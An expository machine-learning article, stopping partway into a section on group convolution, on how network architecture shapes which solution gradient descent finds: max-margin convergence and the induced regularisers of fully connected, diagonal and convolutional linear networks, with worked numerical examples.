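# Implicit bias of architecture: how network structure decides which solution gradient descent finds

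## Why many networks fit the same data, and how training picks one

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means searching for weights that make its outputs match a set of labelled examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them all a little in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than the training data can determine. Many different functions then fit the examples without error, and gradient descent ends at one of them. Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit equally well, even though the loss has no penalty term that favours them.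 Part of this tendency comes from the network's architecture, which is the way its weights combine to produce the function.

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gives an idea of how many solutions there are. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and fitted mixtures of true and random labels just as well. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 training images have correct labels and the other 10,000 have random ones. If a network can fit all of these labels, at least one setting of its weights classifies the 40,000 perfectly and does no better than guessing on the rest. Training on the 40,000 alone could in principle arrive at that setting.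 In practice it does not, and the fit to the training data cannot explain why, because that setting also fits the 40,000 perfectly.

The same experiments suggest that architecture may greatly affect accuracy on new images. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network (one that slides the same small filters across the whole image), had 1.65 million weights, and a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer) had 1.74 million. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images without weight decay (an explicit penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (adding transformed copies of the examples). On new images, the convolutional network was right 85.75 percent of the time and the fully connected one 52.39 percent.

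### Available functions and chosen functions

That 33-point gap has two possible sources. An architecture can limit which functions the network can express, whatever its weights, and it can change which of those functions gradient descent finds. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) treat the first as a matter of representation and the second as a matter of optimisation, and call the corresponding biases by the older terms restriction and preference. Only preference is implicit bias in the strict sense. Zhang's two networks differ in both respects, since there is no reason to think they can express the same set of functions. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much of the gap each effect explains.

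Linear networks make it possible to separate an architecture's effect on training from its effect on which functions the network can represent. A linear network has several layers but no nonlinear units, so its layers multiply out to a single vector β, the predictor. Its output is the inner product β·x, the sum of each entry of the input x times the corresponding entry of β. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared fully connected linear networks with convolutional ones whose filters are as wide as the input. Both kinds can produce any β, as can a linear classifier that adjusts β directly, so all three represent the same functions, and each β has the same loss in all three. If gradient descent ends at different predictors, the difference must come from the parameterisation, which is how the weights combine to form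 β.

### Why the weights grow without limit

A bare linear classifier assigns the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of β·x. The training data are separable if some β puts every training point on its correct side, so that y·(β·x) is positive for every point x with label y. The margin of such a β is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training point, which equals the smallest value of y·(β·x) divided by the length of β. A convenient loss is the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−y·(β·x)) over the training points. The logistic loss, the usual choice in practice, has nearly the same shape once the points lie well inside their correct sides.

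On separable data, neither loss has a minimum at any finite β, because scaling up a β that separates the data always lowers the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that gradient descent cannot converge to a finite β either. From any β, a small step along a separating vector β* lowers every term of the loss, so the gradient is not zero at any finite β. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss must drive the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if the length of β goes to infinity.

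The length makes no difference to the classification, since β and 100β give every input the same sign. What remains to be known is the direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that for every separable dataset the direction of β converges to that of the solution of this problem:

minimise ‖β‖² subject to y·(β·x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Because the constraint fixes the scale, the shortest vector that meets it has the widest margin. The solution is therefore the maximum-margin classifier, the same one a hard-margin support vector machine finds, although here nobody explicitly asked for a wide margin.

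The gradient of the loss is a sum of the training points, each weighted by exp(−y·(β·x)). Because the weight is exponential, a point where y·(β·x) is 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one where it is 20. As β grows, only the points nearest to the boundary, the support vectors, still contribute, and the initial value of β becomes negligible compared with what they have added. In the limit, β is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which for a linear classifier is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

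With a single training point one can follow the whole process by hand. Let x = (3, 1, −1, −1), with label +1. The gradient is always a multiple of x, so β can move only along x. If it starts at zero and the steps are infinitesimally small (an idealisation known as gradient flow), then at time t

β(t) = (x/12) · log(1 + 12t),

where 12 is the squared length of x, 9 + 1 + 1 + 1. The vector x/12 = (0.25, 0.083, −0.083, −0.083) is the shortest one with β·x = 1, just as the theorem requires. Growth is very slow. The output β·x reaches 10 at a time of about 1,800 and 20 only at about 40 million.

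In the general theorem, β(t) is also the maximum-margin vector times log t, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss therefore falls like 1/t while the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so the predictor may still be changing direction long after the loss has become tiny. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a case their theorem does not cover. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. But nearly all of that improvement came before the last training errors had disappeared, so it is rather weak evidence for a slowly widening margin.

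The result also depends on the tail of the loss. Losses with exponential tails lead to the maximum-margin classifier, while losses that fall off only as a power of the output do not (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*).

### The same principle for networks with several layers

In a deeper network, gradient descent adjusts the layers' weights rather than β, so the maximum-margin theorem does not apply directly. A version of the theorem about the weights still holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, written c^L. For plain networks, L is the number of layers. Convolutional layers preserve this property, as do ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) and skip connections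 (which carry a signal past a layer) generally break it.

Here θ is the list of all weights and f(θ; x) is the network's output. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) start their analysis once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly. From then on the weights grow without limit, for much the same reason as before. The normalised margin is the smallest y·f(θ; x) divided by ‖θ‖^L, and it depends only on the direction of θ. Lyu and Li replace it with a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss is log(1/loss) divided by ‖θ‖^L, and prove that this version never decreases. The difference between the smoothed and true margins shrinks as the weights grow.

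Now consider what has to be true if the direction of θ is to settle. The gradient again comes almost entirely from the points with the smallest outputs on the correct side, and in the limit it has to point along θ itself, since otherwise it would go on turning θ. So θ must be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the network's output at those points. These are the first-order conditions for the problem

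minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y·f(θ; x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

The problem is to find the weights with the smallest sum of squares that classify every point with margin 1, where "margin 1" now means an output of at least 1 on the correct side rather than a distance. By homogeneity, this is equivalent to finding the direction with the widest normalised margin, because the wider that margin is, the shorter the weight vector needed to bring the smallest output up to 1.

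Lyu and Li proved that every limit direction of the weights satisfies these conditions. They could not rule out that the weights keep changing direction and have many limit directions, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, showed that this cannot happen in networks built from the usual homogeneous layers, because the normalised weights trace a path of finite length and therefore converge. For sufficiently smooth networks, they also proved that the gradient aligns with the weights. The margins also settled in their experiments with DenseNet, an image classifier with skip connections and bias terms, which the proof does not cover. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues,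 2026) cites a 2025 result by Cai and colleagues that also links gradient descent to a margin-maximisation problem in non-homogeneous networks.

A point that meets the first-order conditions is stationary but need not be the minimum. For a linear classifier such a point is always the minimum, whereas for deeper networks it may not even be a local optimum, as Vardi (2022) stresses in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore does not show that gradient descent finds the smallest weights, and any result that relies on this stronger claim needs a separate argument for each architecture.

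### From small weights to a penalty on the function

Many settings of the weights give the same function, some with a larger sum of squares than others, so the sum of squared weights does not by itself describe what the network computes. Gunasekar and colleagues define the induced regulariser R(β) as the smallest sum of squared weights with which the architecture can produce the predictor β. Minimising the sum of squared weights subject to margin 1 then amounts to minimising R(β) subject to margin 1. The minimisation over weights has the same form for every homogeneous architecture, and the architecture affects which predictor is chosen through R.

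For the bare classifier the weights are β itself and R(β) is ‖β‖². The simplest case in which something new happens is the diagonal network with two layers, which writes each entry of the predictor as a product of two weights, β_i = u_i·v_i. It can still produce every β. To get an entry of size 4 one may take 4 and 1, at a cost of 16 + 1 = 17, or 2 and 2, at a cost of 8. In general u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, because (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, and the two are equal when u and v have the same size. Hence

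R(β) = 2·(|β_1| + |β_2| + |β_3| + |β_4|),

twice the sum of absolute values, where the bare classifier had the sum of squares.

For the training point (3, 1, −1, −1), the constraint is 3β_1 + β_2 − β_3 − β_4 ≥ 1. A unit of absolute value adds up to 3 to the output in the first entry and at most 1 in any other, so the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is β = (1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its sum is 0.33, against 0.5 for x/12, but x/12 has the smaller sum of squares, 0.083 against 0.111. Both predictors classify the training point correctly with output 1. On the input (1, −1, 2, 2), however, the first gives +0.33 and the second −0.17, so they assign it opposite labels.

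Gradient flow on the products does go to this solution, as a direct calculation confirms. Start with every u_i equal to some number a and every v_i equal to zero, so that β begins at zero. The equations have the exact solution

β = (a²/2) · (sinh 6τ, sinh 2τ, −sinh 2τ, −sinh 2τ),

where τ is a rescaled training time that grows without limit. The function sinh is close to its argument when that is small and grows exponentially when it is large. Early in training the entries therefore stand in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −1, as they would for the bare classifier. Later the first entry grows like exp(6τ) and the others only like exp(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the second entry is still about a third of the first; at τ = 1 it is less than a fiftieth. The cause is that the gradient for u_i contains v_i as a factor and the other way round, so that an entry which is already large also grows faster. (How long the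 early phase lasts depends on the size of the starting weights.)

The same example has a stationary point that is not the minimum. If u_1 and v_1 both start at exactly zero, their gradients are zero and they never move. Training can then change only the other three entries of β. If those start as before, β tends to the direction of (0, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3), with a penalty of 2, compared with 2/3 for the best solution. This point meets the first-order conditions in terms of the weights but not in terms of β, because moving a little from the second entry to the first would immediately lower the penalty. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that although the two problems have the same minimum, a stationary point of the problem in the weights may have no significance in the problem in β. A random start avoids this point here, but we cannot assume the same for more complicated networks, which is why Gunasekar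 and colleagues prove their results about predictors directly.

Adding layers to the diagonal network makes it favour sparse predictors, those with few non-zero entries, even more strongly. If each entry β_i is a product of L weights, the induced regulariser is L times the sum of |β_i| raised to the power 2/L. For L = 4, this is four times the sum of the square roots of |β_i|, so the penalty for one entry of size 1 is half the penalty for four entries of size 1/4.

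Aladrah and colleagues reverse the analysis of the product form by choosing a bias first and then looking for a parameterisation that produces it. Their parameterisation draws the learned weights towards +1 and −1, and in their simulations it performs about as well as a model with a tuned explicit penalty. The mechanism relies on the noise and finite steps of stochastic gradient descent (which computes each step from a random batch of examples), so it is related to the weight-norm argument but is not a direct application of it. The result still supports the general point that changing the parameterisation can change which solution training finds, even when the loss and the optimiser stay the same.

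Neither (1/3, 0, 0, 0) nor x/12 is the better classifier in general. The sparse predictor will probably do better if the label depends on one entry of the input, and the spread-out one if it depends a little on all of them. Vardi points out that for linear classifiers a wide margin comes with a standard guarantee of good performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a looser and very common inference, that training prefers "simple" solutions and that these generalise because they are simple. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with its performance on new data. The two positions are compatible. A margin guarantee is useful when the data allow a wide margin in the relevant norm, and no property of gradient descent ensures that they do.

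### Shifts, convolutions and frequencies

Convolutional architectures also introduce symmetry, which the four-entry vector can illustrate. With the entries arranged in a ring, a shift by one place turns (3, 1, −1, −1) into (−1, 3, 1, −1), and the last entry moves to the front. The shifts by zero, one, two and three places form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. For example, a shift by three places undoes a shift by one.

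A circular convolution applies the same filter at every place on the ring. With the scaling that Gunasekar and colleagues use, the filter (1, 1, 0, 0) replaces each entry by half the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour. It turns (3, 1, −1, −1) into (2, 0, −1, 1). It turns the shifted input (−1, 3, 1, −1) into (1, 2, 0, −1), which is the first output shifted by one place. A layer is equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, as here. A function is invariant if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged, as with the sum of the four entries. The difference affects which functions are available for training to choose from. A linear function β·x is invariant under shifts only if all four entries of β are equal, which rules out nearly every linear predictor. Equivariant layers followed by a final layer with free weights need not rule out any.

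The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of waves around the ring. For a vector x with four entries, the coefficient at frequency k is half the sum of x[p]·exp(−2πi·pk/4) over the positions p from 0 to 3, where i is the square root of −1. Frequency 0 is the constant part, frequency 1 is a wave that goes around once, and frequency 2 alternates between plus and minus. Frequency 3 mirrors frequency 1 and adds no information when the entries are real numbers. The vector (3, 1, −1, −1) has coefficients (1, 2−i, 1, 2+i), whose sizes are 1, about 2.24, 1 and about 2.24. The squares of these sizes add up to 12, as do the squares of the original entries.

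A shift changes the phases of these coefficients, meaning where on the ring each wave peaks, but not their sizes. A convolution multiplies each coefficient by its own number, without mixing frequencies. Gunasekar and colleagues use this to show that a linear network of full-width convolutions is a diagonal network in frequency coordinates. Each Fourier coefficient of β is a product of one number from each layer, and the sum of squared weights becomes a penalty on the sizes of those coefficients.

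## Fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks

Gunasekar and colleagues were the first to compare fully connected and convolutional networks that differ only in their parameterisation. Both networks are linear and have L layers and a single output. Every layer of the fully connected network consists of free weights. In the convolutional network, each of the first L − 1 layers applies one circular filter, and the last layer is a vector of free weights.

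For inputs with four entries, a two-layer convolutional network has eight weights, while a two-layer fully connected network with four hidden units has 20. The convolutional network can still represent any predictor β. Its convolution includes a factor of one half, so the filter (2, 0, 0, 0) passes the input on unchanged, and the final weights can then equal β. But the two architectures have different induced regularisers R(β).

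### The fully connected network

Write the layers as matrices W_1, …, W_L, where W_L is a single row, so that the product W_L···W_1 is β written as a row. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The size of a product of matrices is at most the product of their sizes, so ‖β‖ ≤ ‖W_1‖···‖W_L‖. Also, L positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal (the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means). Applied to the squared sizes of the layers, this gives

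‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² ≥ L·(‖W_1‖···‖W_L‖)^(2/L) ≥ L·‖β‖^(2/L).

Some choice of weights reaches this bound. With two layers, let one hidden unit have the input weights β/√‖β‖ and the output weight √‖β‖, and set all other weights to zero. Each layer then contributes ‖β‖ to the sum of squares. Deeper networks work in the same way, with layers of equal size that each pass on a single signal. Hence

R(β) = L·‖β‖^(2/L).

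For the training point x = (3, 1, −1, −1), the predictor x/12 has length 0.289. Its value of R is 0.577 in a two-layer network and 1.310 in a three-layer one. For the sparse predictor (1/3, 0, 0, 0), the values are 0.667 and 1.442. Depth changes these values but not their order, because R increases with the length of β for every L. Among all predictors with an output of at least 1 on the training point, x/12 is the shortest, so it has the smallest R at every depth.

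A formula for R does not prove that gradient descent finds the predictor with the smallest R, since it may stop at a stationary point that is not the minimum. In a fully connected network, the first layer rules this out. By the chain rule, each step changes every row of W_1 by a multiple of the same vector, the weighted sum of training points that would also update a plain linear classifier. With a single training point x, this vector is a multiple of x. As W_1 grows, its starting values become negligible, so all its rows line up with x. Since β is a combination of these rows, it lines up with x too.

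With several training points, the shared vector tends towards a combination z of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. In the limit, W_1 is proportional to v·zᵀ, where v is the column of weights that the later layers apply to the hidden units. Multiplying by those layers gives β proportional to ‖v‖²·z. Since ‖v‖² cannot be negative, β is also a non-negative combination of support vectors, which makes it the maximum-margin classifier. Gunasekar and colleagues give this proof, which does not depend on the number of layers.

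The layers also end up in the arrangement with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, start from the fact that the difference between ‖W_k‖² and ‖W_{k+1}‖² stays constant under gradient flow. As all the layers grow, these differences become small relative to the norms, so the ratio between any two layers' norms approaches one. Each layer also approaches a rank-one matrix, which responds to only one input direction, the direction of the previous layer's output. In their plots, a four-layer network and a single-layer linear classifier reach the same decision boundary. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, used this alignment to prove that the limit direction of the weights is a global minimum of the sum of squares at any depth.

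### Why rotating the data makes no difference

A symmetry argument leads to the same conclusion without a formula for R. Suppose we apply a rotation Q to every training input, so x becomes Qx, and replace the starting matrix W_1 with W_1Qᵀ. Since Qᵀ undoes Q, the new network has the same outputs on the rotated data as the old one on the original data. The gradient for W_1 is a column times a weighted sum of the inputs written as a row, so it is also multiplied on the right by Qᵀ. The gradients for the other layers do not change. The two training runs therefore keep the same relationship at every step, and if the first ends at β, the second ends at Qβ.

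Multiplying W_1 by Qᵀ does not change the sum of its squared entries. If the starting weights are independent normal random numbers with the same variance, the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. Training on rotated data is therefore the same problem as training on the original data, so the training procedure cannot favour predictors that are sparse, smooth or special in any other way that depends on a particular set of axes.

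With a single training point x, rotations that leave x in place do not change the training set. Once the starting weights have become negligible, these rotations cannot change the direction of the learned predictor either. In four dimensions, only multiples of x stay in place under all such rotations, so the predictor must be a multiple of x and cannot be (1/3, 0, 0, 0).

This argument does not require the later layers to be linear, so it also applies to nonlinear networks with a fully connected first layer. It does require plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately, so rotating the inputs does not simply rotate its steps.

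For a convolutional network, the argument fails at the first step, because rotating the inputs arbitrarily and then applying a convolution is usually not equivalent to applying another convolution. Shifts are an exception, since shifting the filter can compensate for shifting the data. A convolutional network trained on the shifted point (−1, 3, 1, −1) therefore learns the shifted version of what it would have learned from (3, 1, −1, −1). But this weaker symmetry still allows a bias toward some frequencies over others.

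### Convolution treats each frequency separately

x̂[k] denotes the Fourier coefficient of x at frequency k, and a star denotes the complex conjugate, which replaces i by −i. In the convention that Gunasekar and colleagues use, convolving x with a filter w multiplies x̂[k] by ŵ[k]*. The filter (1, 1, 0, 0) has the coefficients (1, (1−i)/2, 0, (1+i)/2). The signal x = (3, 1, −1, −1) has the coefficient 2−i at frequency 1, so the output's coefficient there is (2−i)·(1+i)/2 = (3+i)/2. Computing the convolution directly gives the output (2, 0, −1, 1), whose coefficient at frequency 1 is also (2 + 1 + i)/2 = (3+i)/2. The output has no alternating part because the filter's coefficient at frequency 2 is zero.

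The Fourier transform, scaled as here, also preserves inner products. For real vectors a and b, a·b equals the sum of â[k]·b̂[k]* over all frequencies. The two-layer network convolves x with w_1 and takes the inner product of the result with w_2, so its output is the sum of x̂[k]·ŵ_1[k]*·ŵ_2[k]*. The same output is β·x, which is the sum of x̂[k]·β̂[k]*. Since this is true for every x,

β̂[k] = ŵ_1[k]·ŵ_2[k] at every frequency k.

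Lengths are inner products too, so the sum of squared weights is the sum of |ŵ_1[k]|² + |ŵ_2[k]|² over the frequencies. As in the diagonal network, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, and the total is therefore at least twice the sum of |β̂[k]|. To reach that bound, give both filters coefficients of size √|β̂[k]| and let one of them carry the whole phase. Both filters then have real entries, as they must, because the coefficients of a real β at frequencies k and 4 − k are conjugates of each other. So for two layers

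R(β) = 2·(|β̂[0]| + |β̂[1]| + |β̂[2]| + |β̂[3]|).

For the training point, whose coefficients are (1, 2−i, 1, 2+i), finding the cheapest predictor with output 1 takes three short steps.

The output is the sum of x̂[k]·β̂[k]*, and no term can exceed |x̂[k]|·|β̂[k]|. Each unit of |β̂[k]| therefore adds at most √5 ≈ 2.24 to the output at frequencies 1 and 3, and at most 1 at frequencies 0 and 2. To reach an output of 1 with the smallest sum of |β̂[k]|, β must use only frequencies 1 and 3.

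At these two frequencies β̂[k] should have the same phase as x̂[k], since any other phase wastes part of the product. Hence β̂[1] = c·(2−i) for some positive c, and because β is real, β̂[3] = c·(2+i). Each frequency adds 5c to the output. Setting 10c = 1 gives c = 0.1 and

β̂ = (0, 0.2 − 0.1i, 0, 0.2 + 0.1i).

The inverse transform takes half the sum of β̂[k]·exp(+2πi·pk/4). At position 0 this is half of (0.2 − 0.1i) + (0.2 + 0.1i), or 0.2. At position 1, frequency 1 has the factor i and frequency 3 the factor −i, so the result is half of (0.2i + 0.1) + (−0.2i + 0.1), or 0.1. Positions 2 and 3 repeat these values with the opposite sign. The two-layer convolutional network therefore learns the direction of

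β = (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1).

Its output on the training point is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. Its penalty in this network is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, compared with 1.08 for x/12. The sparse predictor (1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is the best choice for a diagonal network, has the largest penalty of the three, 1.33, because a vector with a single non-zero entry contains every frequency equally. A convolutional network with full-width filters thus favours patterns that spread around the whole ring over those confined to one place.

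As for the diagonal network, an exact solution shows how training gets there. Start with the filter (2a, 0, 0, 0) and with final weights of zero. The equations of gradient flow then separate by frequency, and

β̂[k] = (a²/2)·sinh(2·|x̂[k]|·τ)·x̂[k]/|x̂[k]|,

where τ is again rescaled training time. The last factor keeps the phase equal to that of the training point. At τ = 0.1 the coefficient at frequency 0 is 0.44 times as large as the one at frequency 1, close to the ratio in x itself. At τ = 1 it is 0.08 times as large, and at τ = 2 less than a hundredth. Only frequencies 1 and 3 remain in the limit direction.

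The convolutional network learns the predictor (2, 1, −2, −1)/10, where (2, 1, −2, −1) is x without its constant and alternating parts. Adding the same number to all four entries of an input doesn't change this predictor's output, but it does change the output of x/12, the fully connected network's predictor. On the input (1, 1, 2, 1), the fully connected network gives +0.08 and the convolutional one gives −0.2, so they assign opposite labels.

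The convolutional network has not learned to ignore shifts. Moving the training point two places around the ring gives (−1, −1, 3, 1), on which the convolutional predictor outputs −1. It therefore gives the shifted point the wrong label, with the same margin as the correct label has on the original. The predictor x/12 also mislabels the shifted point, but its output is −0.67. A wave that goes around the ring once changes sign when it moves halfway round, so in this example the preference for a single frequency makes the error larger.

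Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, trained two-layer fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks on a regression problem with the single input (1, 2) and target 1. Each time, they started all three networks from the same predictor. With small starting weights, the fully connected network approached the shortest solution, (0.2, 0.4), the diagonal network approached the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 0.5), and the convolutional network approached the one with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients, about (0.33, 0.33).

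### More convolutional layers

With L layers, β̂[k] is a product of L numbers, one from each layer. The inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, used now at each frequency, gives

R(β) = L·(|β̂[0]|^(2/L) + |β̂[1]|^(2/L) + |β̂[2]|^(2/L) + |β̂[3]|^(2/L)).

In the convolutional network, depth changes the power of each term in a sum, rather than the power of one length as in the fully connected network, so it can change which predictor has the smallest penalty. For L above 2, the penalty more strongly favours predictors with few frequencies, just as a deep diagonal network favours those with few entries. The table gives R for three predictors that all output 1 on the training point.

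| Predictor | Frequencies it contains | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1) | 1 and 3 | 0.89 | 2.21 | 3.78 | 5.49 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| x/12 | all four | 1.08 | 3.10 | 5.76 | 8.81 |

With two, three or four layers, the wave at frequencies 1 and 3 is the predictor with the smallest penalty, but with five layers a constant vector has a smaller one. A real wave at these frequencies needs two mirrored coefficients, while a constant vector needs only one. At this depth, the advantage of using a single coefficient outweighs the weaker response of the training point at frequency 0. The alternating vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which contains only frequency 2, has the same penalty as the constant one. The five-layer classifier with the smallest penalty therefore depends only on the average of the four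 entries or only on their alternating sum.

However, gradient descent does not always find the classifier with the lowest penalty. Suppose that, at a given frequency, every layer starts with a coefficient of the same size r, and the phases add up to the phase of x̂[k]. Gradient flow keeps the layers equal, and r grows at the rate |x̂[k]|·r⁴ in rescaled time. So 1/r³ falls at the constant rate 3·|x̂[k]|, and the frequency where it first reaches zero dominates the predictor. If r starts at the same value for all frequencies, frequencies 1 and 3 dominate because |x̂[k]| is largest there. The network then learns (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1), which has a penalty of 5.49, although a predictor with a penalty of 5 exists. For the network to learn the constant vector instead, r would have to start at least 1.31 times as large at frequency 0 as at frequencies 1 and 3 (and larger than at frequency 2). Small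 changes in the starting sizes do not alter either outcome.

### What the theorems assume

To characterize where training ends, Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin, and that the gradient with respect to β also converges in direction. For convolutional networks, they also assume that the phase of each Fourier coefficient of β converges, including coefficients that vanish in the limit. Under these conditions, their theorems hold for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights.

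For fully connected networks, later work proved what Gunasekar and colleagues had assumed. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) showed that the loss goes to zero if the starting point is not stationary and its loss is no higher than that of a network that outputs zero. Without such a condition, gradient flow may never bring the loss to zero. They also proved convergence to the maximum-margin classifier for almost all data whose support vectors span the space that the data occupy. Their 2020 result on directional convergence removed this restriction on the data. A fully connected linear network of any depth converges to the maximum-margin classifier if training at some point brings the loss low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly.

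That 2020 result also covers the direction of the weights in convolutional networks, but it assumes that the loss is already low. Yun and colleagues proved that the loss goes to zero if, at every frequency, the last layer starts with a smaller coefficient than each of the other layers. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the others at random meets this condition with probability 1. Their theorem still assumes that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. In an earlier version, they claimed they didn't need that assumption, but they withdrew the claim after finding a mistake in the proof.

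With only one training point, the gradient with respect to β is always a multiple of x, so its direction cannot change. Yun and colleagues prove a separate theorem for two-layer networks trained on one example. It does not assume convergence and requires only a condition on the starting weights. The starting weights used above, with the final layer at zero, meet this condition, so the prediction (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1) is fully proved.

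### Stationary points that are not minima

For two convolutional layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence to the actual minimum of the sum of |β̂[k]|. The minimisation problem is convex, so any predictor that meets its first-order conditions is a minimum. The difficult part of the proof is dealing with frequencies missing from the limit, because training might have left out a useful one. They show that a frequency with a larger gradient always outgrows one with a smaller gradient, and conclude that the missing frequencies are never the more useful ones.

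With more than two layers, the problem is no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. The first-order conditions fix the relative sizes of the coefficients that β contains but do not constrain those it lacks. In the running example, β can contain or lack frequency 0, frequency 2, and the mirrored pair 1 and 3. Each nonempty combination gives exactly one stationary point, for a total of seven. For three layers, their objective values range from 2.21 for the pair alone to 4.02 for the predictor that contains every frequency. The theorem alone does not determine which of the seven gradient descent reaches.

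Vardi and colleagues constructed cases in which gradient flow ends at a stationary point that is not even a local minimum of the sum of squared weights. One case is a diagonal network with three or more layers, trained on the input (1, 1) with every weight starting at 1. The predictor's two entries stay equal throughout training, so it converges to the direction of (1/2, 1/2). With three layers, the sum of squared weights needed for (1/2, 1/2) is 3.78, compared with 3 for (1, 0), and shifting even a small amount from one entry to the other lowers the sum. The Fourier transform turns this into a convolutional example. On a ring with two positions, the input (√2, 0) has Fourier coefficients (1, 1), and if all filters and the final weights also start at (√2, 0), training proceeds exactly as in the diagonal network.

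A second construction uses a linear network with shared weights, which applies one two-weight filter to each half of the input (4, 0.71, −4, 0.71). The filter starts at (0, 1) and the two final weights start equal. By symmetry, the contributions of 4 and −4 to the filter's gradient cancel at every step, so the filter never uses the largest entries of the input. When the trained weights are scaled so that the network outputs 1, their sum of squares is 2, while the smallest possible sum is 0.35. No unit in this network is inactive, so inactive units cannot explain the result.

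These two examples depend on an exact balance in the starting weights, which a slight disturbance would upset. Vardi and colleagues point out that, for most of their constructions, they assume particular starting weights and do not estimate how likely random ones are to behave the same way. In two-layer linear networks without shared weights, however, the limit direction is the global minimum if every hidden unit keeps some input weight in it. It follows that the predictor in a two-layer diagonal network has the smallest possible sum of absolute values.

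The balance is not always essential. From a range of starting weights, the five-layer convolutional network above ends at a local minimum but misses the predictor with the smallest sum of squared weights. Vardi and colleagues also give a nonlinear example that occurs with positive probability under standard random initialization. Their network has two ReLU units and two training points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. If one unit initially responds to both points and the other to neither, the second unit never changes and the first must classify both points. The resulting sum of squared weights is 8, whereas 3.9 would be enough with one unit for each point.

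For linear networks, with or without shared weights, the limit always satisfies a weaker kind of optimality. Vardi and colleagues proved that each layer of the limit is the smallest possible given the others, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once. This fits the examples, where bringing a missing frequency into β requires adding it to several layers together, because adding it to only one has no effect on the output.

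### Networks with several outputs

All the results so far are for networks with a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues expect them to extend directly to two-dimensional convolutions, and to zero padding if the edges are handled more carefully. Filters narrower than the input require a separate analysis.

The fully connected result changes when the network has several outputs. The predictor is then a matrix with one row for each output, and there is more than one natural way to measure its size. Training the matrix directly favours a small sum of squared entries. For two fully connected layers, Gunasekar and colleagues infer from earlier work on matrix recovery that training favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). This favours matrices of low rank, and they suspect that more layers strengthen the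 effect. The symmetry argument still holds because rotating the inputs does not change the singular values. Depth made no difference with one output because a matrix with a single row has only one singular value, the length of that row.

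## Group-convolutional networks

Shifts around a ring are one kind of symmetry. Rotation can be another, since a microscope picture of cells is equally plausible when turned by 90 degrees. So can permutation, since renumbering the atoms of a molecule gives the same molecule. Engineers build these symmetries into a network by applying each filter under every rotation or permutation, just as an ordinary convolution applies it under every shift. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis of Gunasekar and colleagues from shifts to all finite groups. When the elements of the group do not commute, the Fourier coefficients of the predictor are matrices, and training favours matrices of low rank.

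### Convolution over a group

Take a finite group G and let the input x have one entry for each element of G. On the ring, the entry at position p belongs to the shift by p places. A group convolution with the filter w produces

(x ⋆ w)(u) = (1/√|G|) · the sum over all v in G of w(v)·x(uv),

where |G| is the number of elements and uv is the composition of u and v. For shifts, uv is simply u + v, and the formula gives the circular convolution used so far.

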